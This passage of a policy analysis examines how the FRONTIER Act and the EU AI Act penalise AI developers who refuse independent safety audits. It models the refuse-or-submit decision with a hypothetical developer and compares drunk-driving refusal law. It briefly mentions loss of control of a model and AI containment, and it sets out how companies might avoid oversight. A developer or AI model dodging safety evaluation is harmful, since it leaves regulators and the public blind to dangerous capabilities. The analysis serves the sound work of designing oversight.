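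An IVO has to report at least every six months. The Under Secretary can also require an ad hoc assessment at any time to check earlier findings, see whether the company has made recommended changes, or monitor a significant change in risk. A hacking incident like the one at Hugging Face would be grounds for an ad hoc assessment if it met the bill's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control of a model.

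A developer must be registered and must publish a report before or when it deploys a new model, but it can release the model without waiting for an IVO's approval.

### What would refusal and a bad assessment cost?

The bill treats refusing an assessment very differently from receiving an unfavorable one:

| What the developer does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Denies an IVO the access it is entitled to | $1 million per violation per day |
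| Refuses an ad hoc assessment | $1 million per violation per day |
| Receives an unfavorable assessment | None |
| Fails to respond to an assessment as required | $1 million per violation per day |
| Violates an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day, and criminal penalties if willful |

If Larkfield kept its IVO out for a year, it could owe up to $365 million for a single continuing violation. Each refused request might count as a separate violation, but the bill doesn't specify how to count violations.

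Larkfield also couldn't count on being able to pay the daily penalty instead of complying. The US Attorney General, or any state attorney general who has opted in to receive the IVO's reports, can seek an injunction, which is a court order to comply. Defying an injunction is contempt of court, and a judge can raise the fines until the company complies, so the injunction may matter more to a rich company than the daily penalty.

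After an unfavorable assessment, the company has fourteen days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within thirty days of receiving the assessment, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the assessment. The company can be fined for missing these steps, but not for having inadequate safeguards.

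It is less clear whether the company has to follow the recommendations. No clause expressly imposes a fine for rejecting them, and the rules on IVO licenses seem to account for companies that do. An IVO can lose its license if models it verified have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

Later regulations might make the fixes compulsory. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". That phrase appears in the instructions for licensing IVOs, so it may refer only to an IVO correcting its own faults. But elsewhere the House of Representatives text mentions "corrective action obligations" that apply to risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which supports reading the phrase as covering developers too.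 If so, an unfavorable assessment could cost a developer much more, while the penalty for refusing an assessment would stay the same.

### Emergency orders

The IVO must refer a matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending one. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

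The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the notice if the danger were too close to allow it. The provisional order would last until a final order replaced it or, if the company had asked for a hearing, until seven days after the Secretary's decision, but never more than 45 days. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable only on a new finding. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, in addition to the civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.

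Refusing an audit is not a ground for an emergency order. The Secretary needs a factual basis for a final order, and an IVO that has never tested Heron may be unable to supply one. Records, an earlier assessment or an incident might provide enough evidence, especially for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Without such evidence, the Secretary is in much the same position as the European Commission when it lacks access to a model.

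The bill would also make emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to block export controls imposed for that reason. This would protect developers from improvised restrictions, but make it harder for the government to threaten a company that refused an audit.

### Support, opposition and state preemption

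LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. Obernolte argues in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules.

*What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collects endorsements and so leaves out the bill's opponents, but several of the supporters have reservations. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls it the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but says it has flaws and that passing it looks like "a pretty heavy lift". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the use of private evaluators because their methods can change faster than legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sums up its position in the title of *FRONTIER Act Improves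 on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

The White House has been a more serious obstacle. When the June draft appeared, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the administration had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies. In February, it had told Utah legislators that HB 286, a milder state bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports, was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Utah Senate. Neither episode concerned the FRONTIER Act, but both suggest the administration is unlikely to welcome daily fines for refusing an IVO.

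Much of the dispute has been about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO among the critics of that provision and says that two trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

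The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets, so existing laws might not survive despite the word "new". The bill would also prevent states from making developers give evaluators access to a model or its weights to assess these risks, so states couldn't require stronger audits if the federal ones turned out to be weak.

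The bill's timing is also a problem. Its compliance audits would start a year after enactment at the earliest. IVO assessments would start later, because the Under Secretary first has 180 days to write licensing rules, and very large developers then have a year from the licensing of the first IVO with capacity to take them on. The ban on state requirements has no similar delay. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise supports the bill, wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready. This seems like a basic fix, since Illinois could otherwise lose its audits before any IVO had begun work.

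### After the November 2026 election

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a secondary referral to the Science Committee. After the Hugging Face break-in, one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

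Democrats then won both chambers, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

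That would resolve much of the preemption dispute in the states' favor, and Illinois could keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones. It might also lead Republicans to withdraw their support for the bill. H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need dozens of Republican votes in the House and eleven in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but says its scope and timing are uncertain under divided government.

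Some rival proposals are closer to requiring a test before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far only an outline, would require federal approval before a company released a high-risk system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), such systems would have to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities. A company that refused the test therefore could not release its system.

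## When does it pay to refuse an audit rather than risk failing it?

A company that cannot release a model until an outsider has tested it has little reason to refuse the test. Under the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, however, a company could usually keep selling a model while refusing access and accumulating fines. Refusing is then cheaper if the expected fines are less than the expected cost of a bad result. Simple algebra shows where that threshold lies, and why a small penalty mostly persuades the companies that expect to lose least from an audit.

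### The cost of submitting and the cost of refusing

The decision depends on five quantities:

- p is the developer's own estimate of the chance that an audit would produce an adverse finding.
- L is the loss that would follow an adverse finding, for example from a delayed release.
- c is what the audit itself costs the developer, including staff time, computing power and the risk of leaks.
- S is the expected refusal penalty, meaning the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.
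- d is the chance that the same finding would emerge even if the developer refused, perhaps through a whistleblower, an incident or customers' own experiments.

A developer that submits pays c for certain and expects to lose pL on top of it. A developer that refuses expects to pay S and to lose dpL, since refusing doesn't help if the finding comes out anyway. Submitting is therefore at least as cheap when

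c + pL ≤ S + dpL

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(1 − d)L ≤ S − c. Dividing by (1 − d)L gives the threshold:

p* = (S − c) / ((1 − d)L)

A developer does better to submit if its estimate is at or below p* and to refuse if its estimate is higher. If p* is 100% or more, every developer does better to submit. If the expected penalty is smaller than the cost of the audit, p* is negative, and even a developer certain that its model is harmless saves money by refusing.

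As the penalty for refusing rises, the developers who least expect an adverse finding submit first. Suppose three developers put their chance of one at 1%, 15% and 60%. If the penalty is just large enough to make developers submit when that chance is below 5%, only the first will submit, and raising the threshold to 20% brings in the second. The developer at 60%, whose model an evaluator most needs to see, is the last to submit. Until it does, the regulator's records may be misleadingly reassuring, because most of the models tested will have passed.

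The estimate p is the company's belief, and it may be wrong. Larkfield's poor tests missed most of what Heron can do, so Larkfield might put p at 1% and submit willingly, and the evaluator could then find what those tests missed. If the penalty for refusing is weak, a rival with an equally dangerous model but better internal tests would know to refuse, and its model could go unaudited.

### A worked example

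Suppose Larkfield now has an annual turnover of $60 billion. It expects an adverse finding to delay Heron's release by 90 days, which would cost it $50 million a day, or $4.5 billion in total. An audit would cost $10 million. Larkfield can release Heron while refusing the audit, and it believes that nobody will discover Heron's abilities without one, so d is zero. All the figures in this example are invented except the penalty rates below, which come from the AI Act and the FRONTIER Act.

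Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation at the maximum of $1 million a day would cost Larkfield $90 million over the 90 days. Refusing would have the lower expected cost if the chance of a bad result were above ($90 million − $10 million) / $4.5 billion, or about 1.8%. Few companies could be more than 98% sure of a good result for a new frontier model. If Larkfield had to refuse for a full year to avoid the finding, it would owe $365 million, and the threshold would still be only about 8%.

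The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.8 billion for Larkfield. If Larkfield were certain to pay all of it, the threshold would be about 40%. If it saw an even chance of paying the maximum or nothing, the expected penalty would halve and the threshold would be about 20%. If refusing cost Larkfield the same $4.5 billion as an adverse finding, the threshold would be about 99.8%, just under 100% because the audit itself costs money.

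Larkfield's $4.5 billion loss from delay is 30% of a quarter's turnover, which might be too high for a model that only slightly improves on the last one. Halving the loss doubles every threshold, so reducing the loss from an adverse finding can work as well as raising the refusal penalty. But even at half the loss, the penalty for a single FRONTIER Act violation gives a threshold of only 3.6%.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would require developers to take part in federal testing and prohibit them from deploying a model unless they complied, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Larkfield could treat that minimum as a business cost, because it is only 2% of the $50 million that the company loses from a day's delay, though the actual fine could be higher. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* takes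 the opposite view, that the penalty is enough to hurt even the largest companies and would probably stop them from treating fines as a business cost. The ban on deployment would matter much more than the minimum fine if a court enforced it, because Larkfield would then lose $50 million for every day it refused.

### If the finding may come out anyway

Refusing is worth less to a developer that expects others to discover what the audit would have found. The table gives Larkfield's threshold for three values of d:

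| Expected refusal penalty | d = 0 | d = 50% | d = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FRONTIER Act violation for 90 days ($90 million) | 1.8% | 3.6% | 18% |
| Maximum EU fine at even odds ($900 million) | 20% | 40% | Every developer submits |
| Maximum EU fine for certain ($1.8 billion) | 40% | 80% | Every developer submits |
| Same cost as an adverse finding ($4.5 billion) | 99.8% | Every developer submits | Every developer submits |

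The chance of discovery probably varies a lot between models. Thousands of customers will try a released model on hacking problems, and some will publish what they find. Only the company's own staff see a model used internally, so d may be close to zero unless there is a leak or an accident. The same fine is likely to work less well for internal models, which outsiders already know least about.

The algebra assumes that a finding costs the same whenever it emerges, but a law could make it cost more after a refusal. If the law doubled the loss and the finding had a 50% chance of coming out despite the refusal, the expected loss from a finding would be the same whether Larkfield refused or submitted. Any refusal penalty above the $10 million cost of the audit would then make submitting cheaper. Protection for whistleblowers and good incident reporting would also help, by raising d.

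### Several violations, or a court order

The FRONTIER Act's fines could exceed $1 million a day because the House of Representatives text makes several duties separately punishable, including retaining an IVO, giving it access, and obtaining an ad hoc assessment. If a court counted ten simultaneous violations throughout the 90 days, Larkfield would owe up to $900 million and its threshold would rise to about 20%, the same as for an EU fine at even odds. Refusing would become as expensive as failing at about fifty simultaneous violations.

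An injunction could have a larger effect. If Larkfield thought a court was 90% likely to order the test anyway, refusing would mostly postpone the finding. With a single daily fine, the threshold would be about 20%, slightly above the 18% in the table because Larkfield would probably also end up paying for the audit.

This assumes the order comes early enough to cause the full loss. If the court took six months to rule, Larkfield could sell Heron in the meantime. After the ruling, the bill's daily maximum would no longer limit Larkfield's fines, because a judge can raise contempt fines until a company complies. A contempt fine of $50 million a day would cancel out everything Larkfield gained by keeping Heron on sale. The bill's daily fine would be added to that, so every developer in Larkfield's position would do better to submit.

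### The size of a penalty and its likelihood

This way of thinking comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders don't need unusual motives, because they may just face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offenses as well as robbery and murder. It seems to fit a company deciding whether to admit an evaluator at least as well as a burglar.

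In such a model, a legislature can make up for uncertain enforcement with a larger fine. A company that is indifferent to risk treats an even chance of losing $1.8 billion like a certain loss of $900 million, so doubling the fine would restore its effect. But the European Commission cannot raise a fine above the 3% ceiling. If Larkfield has an even chance of being fined, no fine the Commission can impose would raise the company's threshold above 20%.

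The Commission might do better to make fines more certain. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects the number of offenses more than changing its severity. It is hard to know whether this is true of large companies. An open refusal is easy to detect, so the uncertainty is about whether the regulator will impose a fine, how large it will be and whether a court will reduce it.

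Delay also reduces the effective size of a fine. If Larkfield expected to pay the maximum EU fine two years after refusing, and could earn 10% a year on the money until then, the fine would be equivalent to paying about $1.5 billion at the time of the decision. The threshold would fall from 40% to about 33%. A developer that thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry might discount the fine far more heavily.

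Becker looked for the level of enforcement that minimizes the total loss to society, and accepted that some offenses would still occur and go unpunished. A regulator might likewise let a company decline a test of a minor update if the test was expensive and unlikely to find anything. But the regulator would do better to exempt such tests than to set a penalty so low that companies could also refuse the important ones.

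### Is the penalty a price?

If Larkfield pays $90 million to keep evaluators away from Heron for 90 days, it may regard the money as a fee. *Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) explains why the difference between a fee and a penalty matters. *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a summary of that article in the magazine *Regulation*, defines a price as money owed for doing something permitted and a sanction as a penalty for doing something forbidden. A price rises gradually with the amount of the activity, whereas even a slight violation brings the full sanction.

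Cooter suggests distinguishing a price from a sanction by what makes the amount vary. A price usually depends on the harm done, regardless of the person's state of mind, while a sanction usually depends on state of mind and need not follow the harm. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine has features of both. It resembles a price because it doesn't require proof that the company meant to obstruct the IVO, and because the total grows with each day of refusal. But it doesn't depend on how much harm an untested model might do. The possibility of an injunction also makes it more like a sanction, because a court can take away the option of paying and continuing to refuse. EU fines require intention or negligence, so they are formally closer to sanctions, but a company with enough to hide could still decide to pay one.

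Cooter's reasoning favors a sanction, rather than a price, for refusing an audit. He recommends prices when officials can measure the harm in each case but don't know how much of the activity is best, and sanctions when they know what behavior they want but cannot measure the harm. A regulator that has lawfully demanded a test knows what it wants the developer to do, but it cannot measure the harm that might come from not testing the model, because that depends on what the test would have shown.

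A regulator that relied on charging developers for refusing an audit would have to guess how dangerous each untested model is and set the charge to match. If it guessed too low, the developer with the most dangerous model would be the most likely to pay rather than be audited.

Cooter also argues that when a sanction is large enough to deter most people, they respond less to moderate changes in its size than to changes in which conduct it punishes. Once the penalty for refusing an audit is that large, developers will presumably argue less about whether to give access and more about what counts as access, so a strong penalty needs a clear definition of refusal.

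Whether a penalty is large enough also depends on what the company gains by disobeying. The FRONTIER Act would forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, with a fine of only $10,000 a day. That could be enough, because filing the statement is cheap and reveals little more than the company's owners, addresses and contacts. An audit can cost a developer billions of dollars if it goes badly, so the penalty for refusing one has to be far larger.

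### What a refusal reveals

If regulators, customers and investors treat a refusal as a sign of a bad result, the developer suffers some of the losses it was trying to avoid, in addition to any fine. This is the economic argument for adverse inference. In its strongest form, it implies that almost every developer would submit even without a fine.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) models the idea as a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer, and suggests that a regulated firm and its regulator could be in a similar position. The salesman has several pieces of information about a product's quality, which he can report precisely, describe vaguely or withhold, but he cannot lie. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible, and interprets vagueness with that in mind. Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's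 decision. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) is the other standard source for the result, and Milgrom describes his own proof as essentially the same as Grossman's.

A hypothetical example shows how developers who stay silent come to disclose their scores. Four developers have models that solve 2, 6, 10 and 14 out of 20 hacking tasks. Each knows its own score and wants the regulator to think the score is low.

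1. If all four stay silent, the regulator assumes the average score, which is 8. The developers with scores of 2 and 6 do better to reveal them.
2. Only the developers with 10 and 14 are still silent, so the regulator now assumes 12. The developer with 10 reveals its score.
3. The only silent developer left must have the score of 14, so its silence has concealed nothing.

Milgrom's proof skips the steps. A salesman can always disclose everything, so he will never give a vague report that makes the buyer think worse of him than the truth would. In equilibrium the buyer's opinions are right on average, so if vagueness earned some salesmen a better opinion than they deserved, it would earn others a worse one, who would then disclose everything. Nobody therefore gains by being vague.

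The argument works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom acknowledges that his model takes this to an extreme, since the buyer can even verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." A regulator can easily see that a company has turned down a formal request, but customers may never hear about it. The Commission, for example, did not name the companies that received its first information requests. Under the FRONTIER Act, refusals would be harder to hide. The IVO's report must describe material limits on its access, and the company can redact the public version only for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or personal information, not to avoid embarrassment.

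Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that picks which five tests an evaluator runs is in much the same position. Its good results should reassure the regulator less than if the evaluator had picked the tests.

### Why a silent company may have nothing to hide

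Silence reveals less when a company might have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, even when disclosing it would not help competitors. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) describes how this uncertainty leads to only partial disclosure.

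Adding four more developers to the example shows why. They have never tested their models and cannot prove that they haven't. On average, their models would also score 8. The developers with scores of 2 and 6 still reveal them. The silent group now consists of the four untested models and the models that score 10 and 14, so its average is about 9.3. The developers with scores of 10 and 14 would look worse if they revealed them, so they stay silent. The regulator can no longer tell either of them from a developer that has done no tests.

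This is a bigger problem for requests for documents than for requests for the model. A developer that hasn't run a test has no results to hand over, but it can still hand over its model, and the evaluator can run the test. A lack of testing may therefore explain why a developer provides no results, but not why it refuses to admit an evaluator.

A developer may still have innocent reasons to refuse an audit. It may fear that evaluators will leak its training methods or mishandle a copy of a dangerous model. Suppose an audit would find 20% of frontier models dangerous. Developers of these models refuse audits 90% of the time, while developers of harmless models refuse 30% of the time because they worry about leaks. Of every 100 developers, 42 refuse, and 18 of those have dangerous models. A refusal therefore raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 43%. That is a good reason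 to investigate further, but most of the developers that refuse in this example have harmless models.

If only 2% of the developers with harmless models refused, the chance would be about 92%. Regulators can therefore make a refusal more informative by removing the innocent reasons for it, with secure premises, strict confidentiality and reasonable scheduling. A larger fine can also strengthen the adverse inference from a refusal, because a developer that is confident in its model may accept some risk of leaks to avoid the fine.

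Adverse inference is also more practical than a fine, because a regulator setting a fine has to estimate how much an adverse finding would cost each company, which the company knows much better. If a refusal brings the same restrictions as an adverse finding, the penalty for refusing matches the penalty for failing, whether the delay would cost the company $50 million or $5 billion. Even a weaker rule would help. If Larkfield faced the $90 million fine and an even chance of the same 90-day delay, its threshold would rise from 1.8% to about 52%.

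In the example with many innocent refusals, a regulator that restricted every untested model as dangerous would be wrong more often than right. It could still defend the restrictions as a penalty for refusing, or as a precaution until the model is tested, but it shouldn't claim that refusal proves a model dangerous.

### Should refusing cost more than failing?

For every developer to submit, even one certain to fail, the expected refusal penalty has to be at least c + (1 − d)L. If the finding cannot come out any other way, refusing has to cost more than failing by the cost of the audit. For Larkfield, that means $4.51 billion instead of $4.5 billion.

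If the expected penalty for refusing equals the cost of failing, Larkfield should submit however pessimistic it is about passing, provided the chance of the finding coming out anyway is above about 0.2%. If that chance is large, the penalty can be well below the cost of failing. At 50%, an expected penalty of $2.26 billion would be enough. But a regulator would be unwise to rely on a high chance of discovery, because the company bases its decision on its own estimate of that chance.

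Equal penalties for refusing and failing work best when both have the same practical consequence, such as an immediate delay. A fine has to be larger on paper to have the same effect, because a company may expect to pay it late or not at all. To match Larkfield's expected loss, a fine would have to be about 7.5% of its turnover if the company were certain to pay it, or about 15%, five times the EU's maximum, if it had a 50% chance of paying it.

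Refusing should also cost more than failing if an audit might expose wrongdoing. Suppose Larkfield had falsely told the public that Heron could not hack. An adverse finding would then cost it $4.5 billion from the delay and, say, another $3 billion in fines and lawsuits. If refusing cost only $4.5 billion, Larkfield would do better to refuse whenever it thought the chance of an adverse finding was above 60%. A refusal penalty equal to the usual cost of failing would deter an honest company from refusing, but not one that expected the audit to expose a lie.

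Setting the penalty far higher than this has drawbacks. If refusing cost Larkfield three times as much as failing, it might give in to an excessive or unlawful demand because it could not afford to lose in court. It would also pay a ruinous penalty if it honestly misunderstood what access it had to give. Some margin over the expected cost of failing is sensible, especially when regulators cannot estimate that cost well, but it works best if developers can quickly challenge a bad request.

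## What do drunk-driving and anti-doping rules show about punishing refusal?

For decades, drivers and athletes have faced penalties for refusing tests, with mixed results. Many US states suspend a driver's license for longer after a refused breath test than after a failed one. Even so, the average state refusal rate in 2011 was 24%, partly because refusing can help a driver escape a criminal conviction. Athletes have less to gain by refusing, because refusing to give a sample normally brings the same four-year ban as testing positive for steroids. Companies differ from drivers and athletes in important ways, but few other penalties for refusal have been in use for as long.

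### Implied consent and three kinds of penalty

Under an implied consent law, a driver agrees to testing by accepting a license. *Breath Test Refusals* (Berning, Beirness and colleagues, 2007) reports that every US state has some form of this rule, and that it covers breath, blood and urine samples that police properly request. A driver can still refuse, but the state can then impose a penalty, usually a license suspension. The licensing agency typically does this separately from any criminal case, so a driver can lose the license without a conviction.

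Many states make this suspension longer for refusing than for failing. These are the usual periods for an adult with no earlier offense:

| State | Failed test | Refused test |
|---|---|---|
| California | 4 months | 1 year |
| Florida | 6 months | 1 year |
| Massachusetts | 30 days | 180 days |

California adds penalties for drivers who refuse a test and are later convicted of drunk driving. Since October 2025, even a first refusal has been a crime in Florida, punishable by up to 60 days in jail.

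The UK's Road Traffic Act 1988 punishes refusing a test about as severely as failing one. A driver who refuses an evidential test at the police station without a reasonable excuse, such as a medical inability to give a sample, faces the same maximum penalty as one who fails it. Both can get up to six months in prison and an unlimited fine, and both lose their license for at least a year.

When a driver refuses a test, the court doesn't know how drunk they were, so under sentencing guidelines for England and Wales it relies on other evidence, such as how they drove. A driver who deliberately refuses can expect a ban of 17 to 28 months, the same as for a high reading, or 29 to 36 months if obviously very drunk, the same as for a very high reading. A very drunk driver therefore gains little by refusing, and a driver barely over the limit is worse off, because failing the test would bring a ban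 of only 12 to 16 months.

In Rhode Island, the penalty for refusing a breath test has traditionally been lighter than the penalty for failing one. The state treats a first refusal as a civil violation, whereas drunk driving is a crime. Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup (2005) found in *Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement* that Rhode Island took no administrative action against the licenses of drivers who failed, and that its courts did not admit a refusal as evidence. A driver could accept a license suspension for refusing and have a good chance of avoiding a criminal record.

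### How often do drivers refuse?

*Breath Test Refusal Rates in the United States* (Namuswe, Coleman and Berning, 2014), a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has the fullest figures for 2011. It used existing records requested from the states, which were enough to calculate refusal rates for 34, counting Puerto Rico as a state. The average rate was 24% with each state counted equally and 19% weighted by population, and the median was 18%. Rates ranged from 1% in Puerto Rico to 82% in Florida.

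Some of that spread probably comes from record-keeping. Many states did not record drivers who took the test and passed. Suppose police ask 100 drivers to take a test: 20 refuse, 60 fail and 20 pass. The refusal rate is 20%, but a state that leaves out those who passed would report 25%. Some states used drunk-driving convictions to estimate how many tests police requested, which can miss drivers who took the test but were never convicted.

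Florida's 82% refusal rate, cited in the *2019 Campaign Report* from the advocacy group Mothers Against Drunk Driving, looks especially doubtful. Florida has roughly half as many people as California but reported only about a seventh as many test requests. If its records omitted many of the drivers who took the test, the real rate would be much lower. Florida's reported rate had been 40% in 2005.

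Other figures are just as hard to believe. Utah's reported rate fell from 52% in 1996 to 18% a year later, and Tennessee's fell from 36% in 2001 to 9% in 2011. Rhode Island had the highest rate in the 2001 data, at 85%, but the ACLU of Rhode Island's *Blurred Vision* (2006) calls the raw numbers "extremely murky" and argues that the true rate was much lower. The ACLU opposed tougher refusal laws, so it had a reason to find fault with the data. However, Namuswe and colleagues describe similar problems across the country.

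### Did refusals fall where the penalty rose?

Weak evidence suggests that drivers refuse alcohol tests less often when refusal is an offense. In 2002, eight states treated refusal as an offense in some form. Zwicker and colleagues had refusal rates for seven of them, which averaged 17.6%, compared with 26% for the other states. The gap could easily be chance, because the lower average covers only seven states, whose rates ranged from 5% in California to 40% in Ohio.

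Trends from 1996 to 2001 are no clearer. Six of the eight states where refusals fell significantly had "hard" suspensions, which allow no driving at all for a set period, but so did five of the seven states where refusals rose. Refusal was not a crime in any of the states where refusals rose, or in most of those where they fell.

A change within one state is usually better evidence than a comparison between states. In 1998 Minnesota increased the penalties for drivers with very high alcohol readings, which gave the drunkest drivers more reason to refuse the test. But refusals fell among first-time offenders and hardly changed among drivers with earlier convictions. Zwicker and colleagues suggest that Minnesota's strong refusal law may explain this. That law was already in force before 1998, so it better explains why refusals didn't rise than why they fell.

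Florida made a second refusal a crime shortly before Zwicker and colleagues wrote, and they thought this might reduce refusals by repeat offenders. The statewide refusal rate was 37% in 2001 and 40% in 2005. This increase doesn't show that the law failed, because most refusers may have been first-timers, whom it didn't affect. The law's extension to first refusals in 2025 should be a better test if Florida now counts its tests properly.

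Even perfect records would leave it uncertain why refusal rates differ between states. A state may raise its penalty because many drivers refuse, which would make tough penalties appear to go with high refusal rates. States also differ in how readily judges issue warrants and how often prosecutors accept a plea to a lesser charge. Police also choose whom to test, and if officers in one state ask many drivers who turn out to be sober, its refusal rate will be low whatever the penalty. Namuswe and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2011 refusal rates rose in 12 of the 28 states they could compare, fell in 11 and stayed the same in 5, but they did not try to determine why.

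### What drivers gain by refusing

Zwicker and colleagues interviewed police, prosecutors, judges and defense lawyers in five states with above-average refusal rates. In Florida, both prosecutors and defense lawyers thought refusing a test was worthwhile even for a first offense, because the consequences were milder than those of a conviction. The license suspension for refusing was officially longer, but a driver who had not refused before could get a hardship permit and keep driving.

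In Oklahoma the suspensions for refusing and failing were nearly the same, so the criminal case mattered more in deciding whether to take the test. Everyone interviewed there agreed that any offender was better off refusing. Most first-time offenders reportedly took the test anyway, while repeat offenders usually refused. In all five states, repeat offenders faced milder consequences for refusing than for failing. This fits the refusal threshold for companies, under which those that expect to lose the most from a test are the last to submit.

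Connecticut and Maryland had made testing the better choice for first-time offenders, but many still refused. About three-quarters of the drivers who refused in Connecticut were first-time offenders, who would have faced the same criminal penalties and a much shorter license suspension if they had taken the test and failed. Officials attributed the refusals to a lack of understanding. People under arrest have little time to compare penalties, and being drunk makes it harder. A company with lawyers should understand its position much better, so it may respond more to a well-designed penalty and exploit a badly designed one more quickly.

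A later NHTSA summary of drunk-driving prosecutions found that drivers who refused testing often received stronger sanctions, and suggested that drivers who know the courts may take the test for that reason. The places studied included Omaha and Minnesota's Ramsey County, both in states where refusal was already a crime, which may be why the result differs from the interviews in Florida and Oklahoma.

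State officials who replied to Namuswe and colleagues expected refusals to stay high wherever failing a test brought a heavier sanction than refusing it. They recommended that suspensions for refusing last at least as long as those for failing. This is the opinion of people who run the system, and the study did not test it.

### Getting the test anyway

Police can also make refusal pointless by getting a warrant to draw blood. Some states hold "no refusal weekends", when judges are available around the clock to sign warrants. According to Zwicker and colleagues, warrants had reportedly eliminated the refusal problem in at least one part of Louisiana, in cases where judges issued them. Louisiana's refusal rate later fell from 39% in 2005 to 23% in 2011, the largest drop among states with data for both years, though nobody has shown that warrants caused it.

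A driver who will be tested anyway has little reason to refuse, unless the delay gives them time to sober up. But states noticed that if a clerk records a forced blood test as an ordinary failed test, the driver gets the shorter suspension meant for people who cooperated. Officials therefore recommended that forced tests still count as refusals. The same rule would suit a developer that allows an audit only after losing in court. Otherwise, it could delay the audit for months and then claim credit for submitting to it.

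### Refusal as evidence, and refusal as a crime

The US Supreme Court has let states use a driver's refusal to take an alcohol test as evidence at trial. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), a driver under arrest refused a blood test, saying he was too drunk to pass it. He argued that using his refusal as evidence violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to testify against themselves. The Court disagreed because the state could lawfully have made him take the test, so letting him choose between the test and the consequences of refusing did not force him to incriminate himself. The Court allowed the evidence even though police had warned him only that he could lose his license, not that the jury might hear of his refusal.

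*Neville* permits an adverse inference but doesn't require one. By 2002 nearly every state admitted refusals in criminal cases, but Zwicker and colleagues say that most did not allow them as evidence of guilt. Massachusetts and Rhode Island did not admit them at all, and had the third-highest and highest refusal rates, respectively, in the 2001 comparison. This is consistent with drivers fearing the inference, but two states are very little evidence, especially when one of the figures is disputed.

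In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Court considered whether a state could go further and make refusal itself a crime. It decided three cases together:

- Danny Birchfield refused a blood test in North Dakota. The Court reversed his conviction because police had no warrant.
- William Bernard refused a breath test in Minnesota. The Court upheld the criminal case against him.
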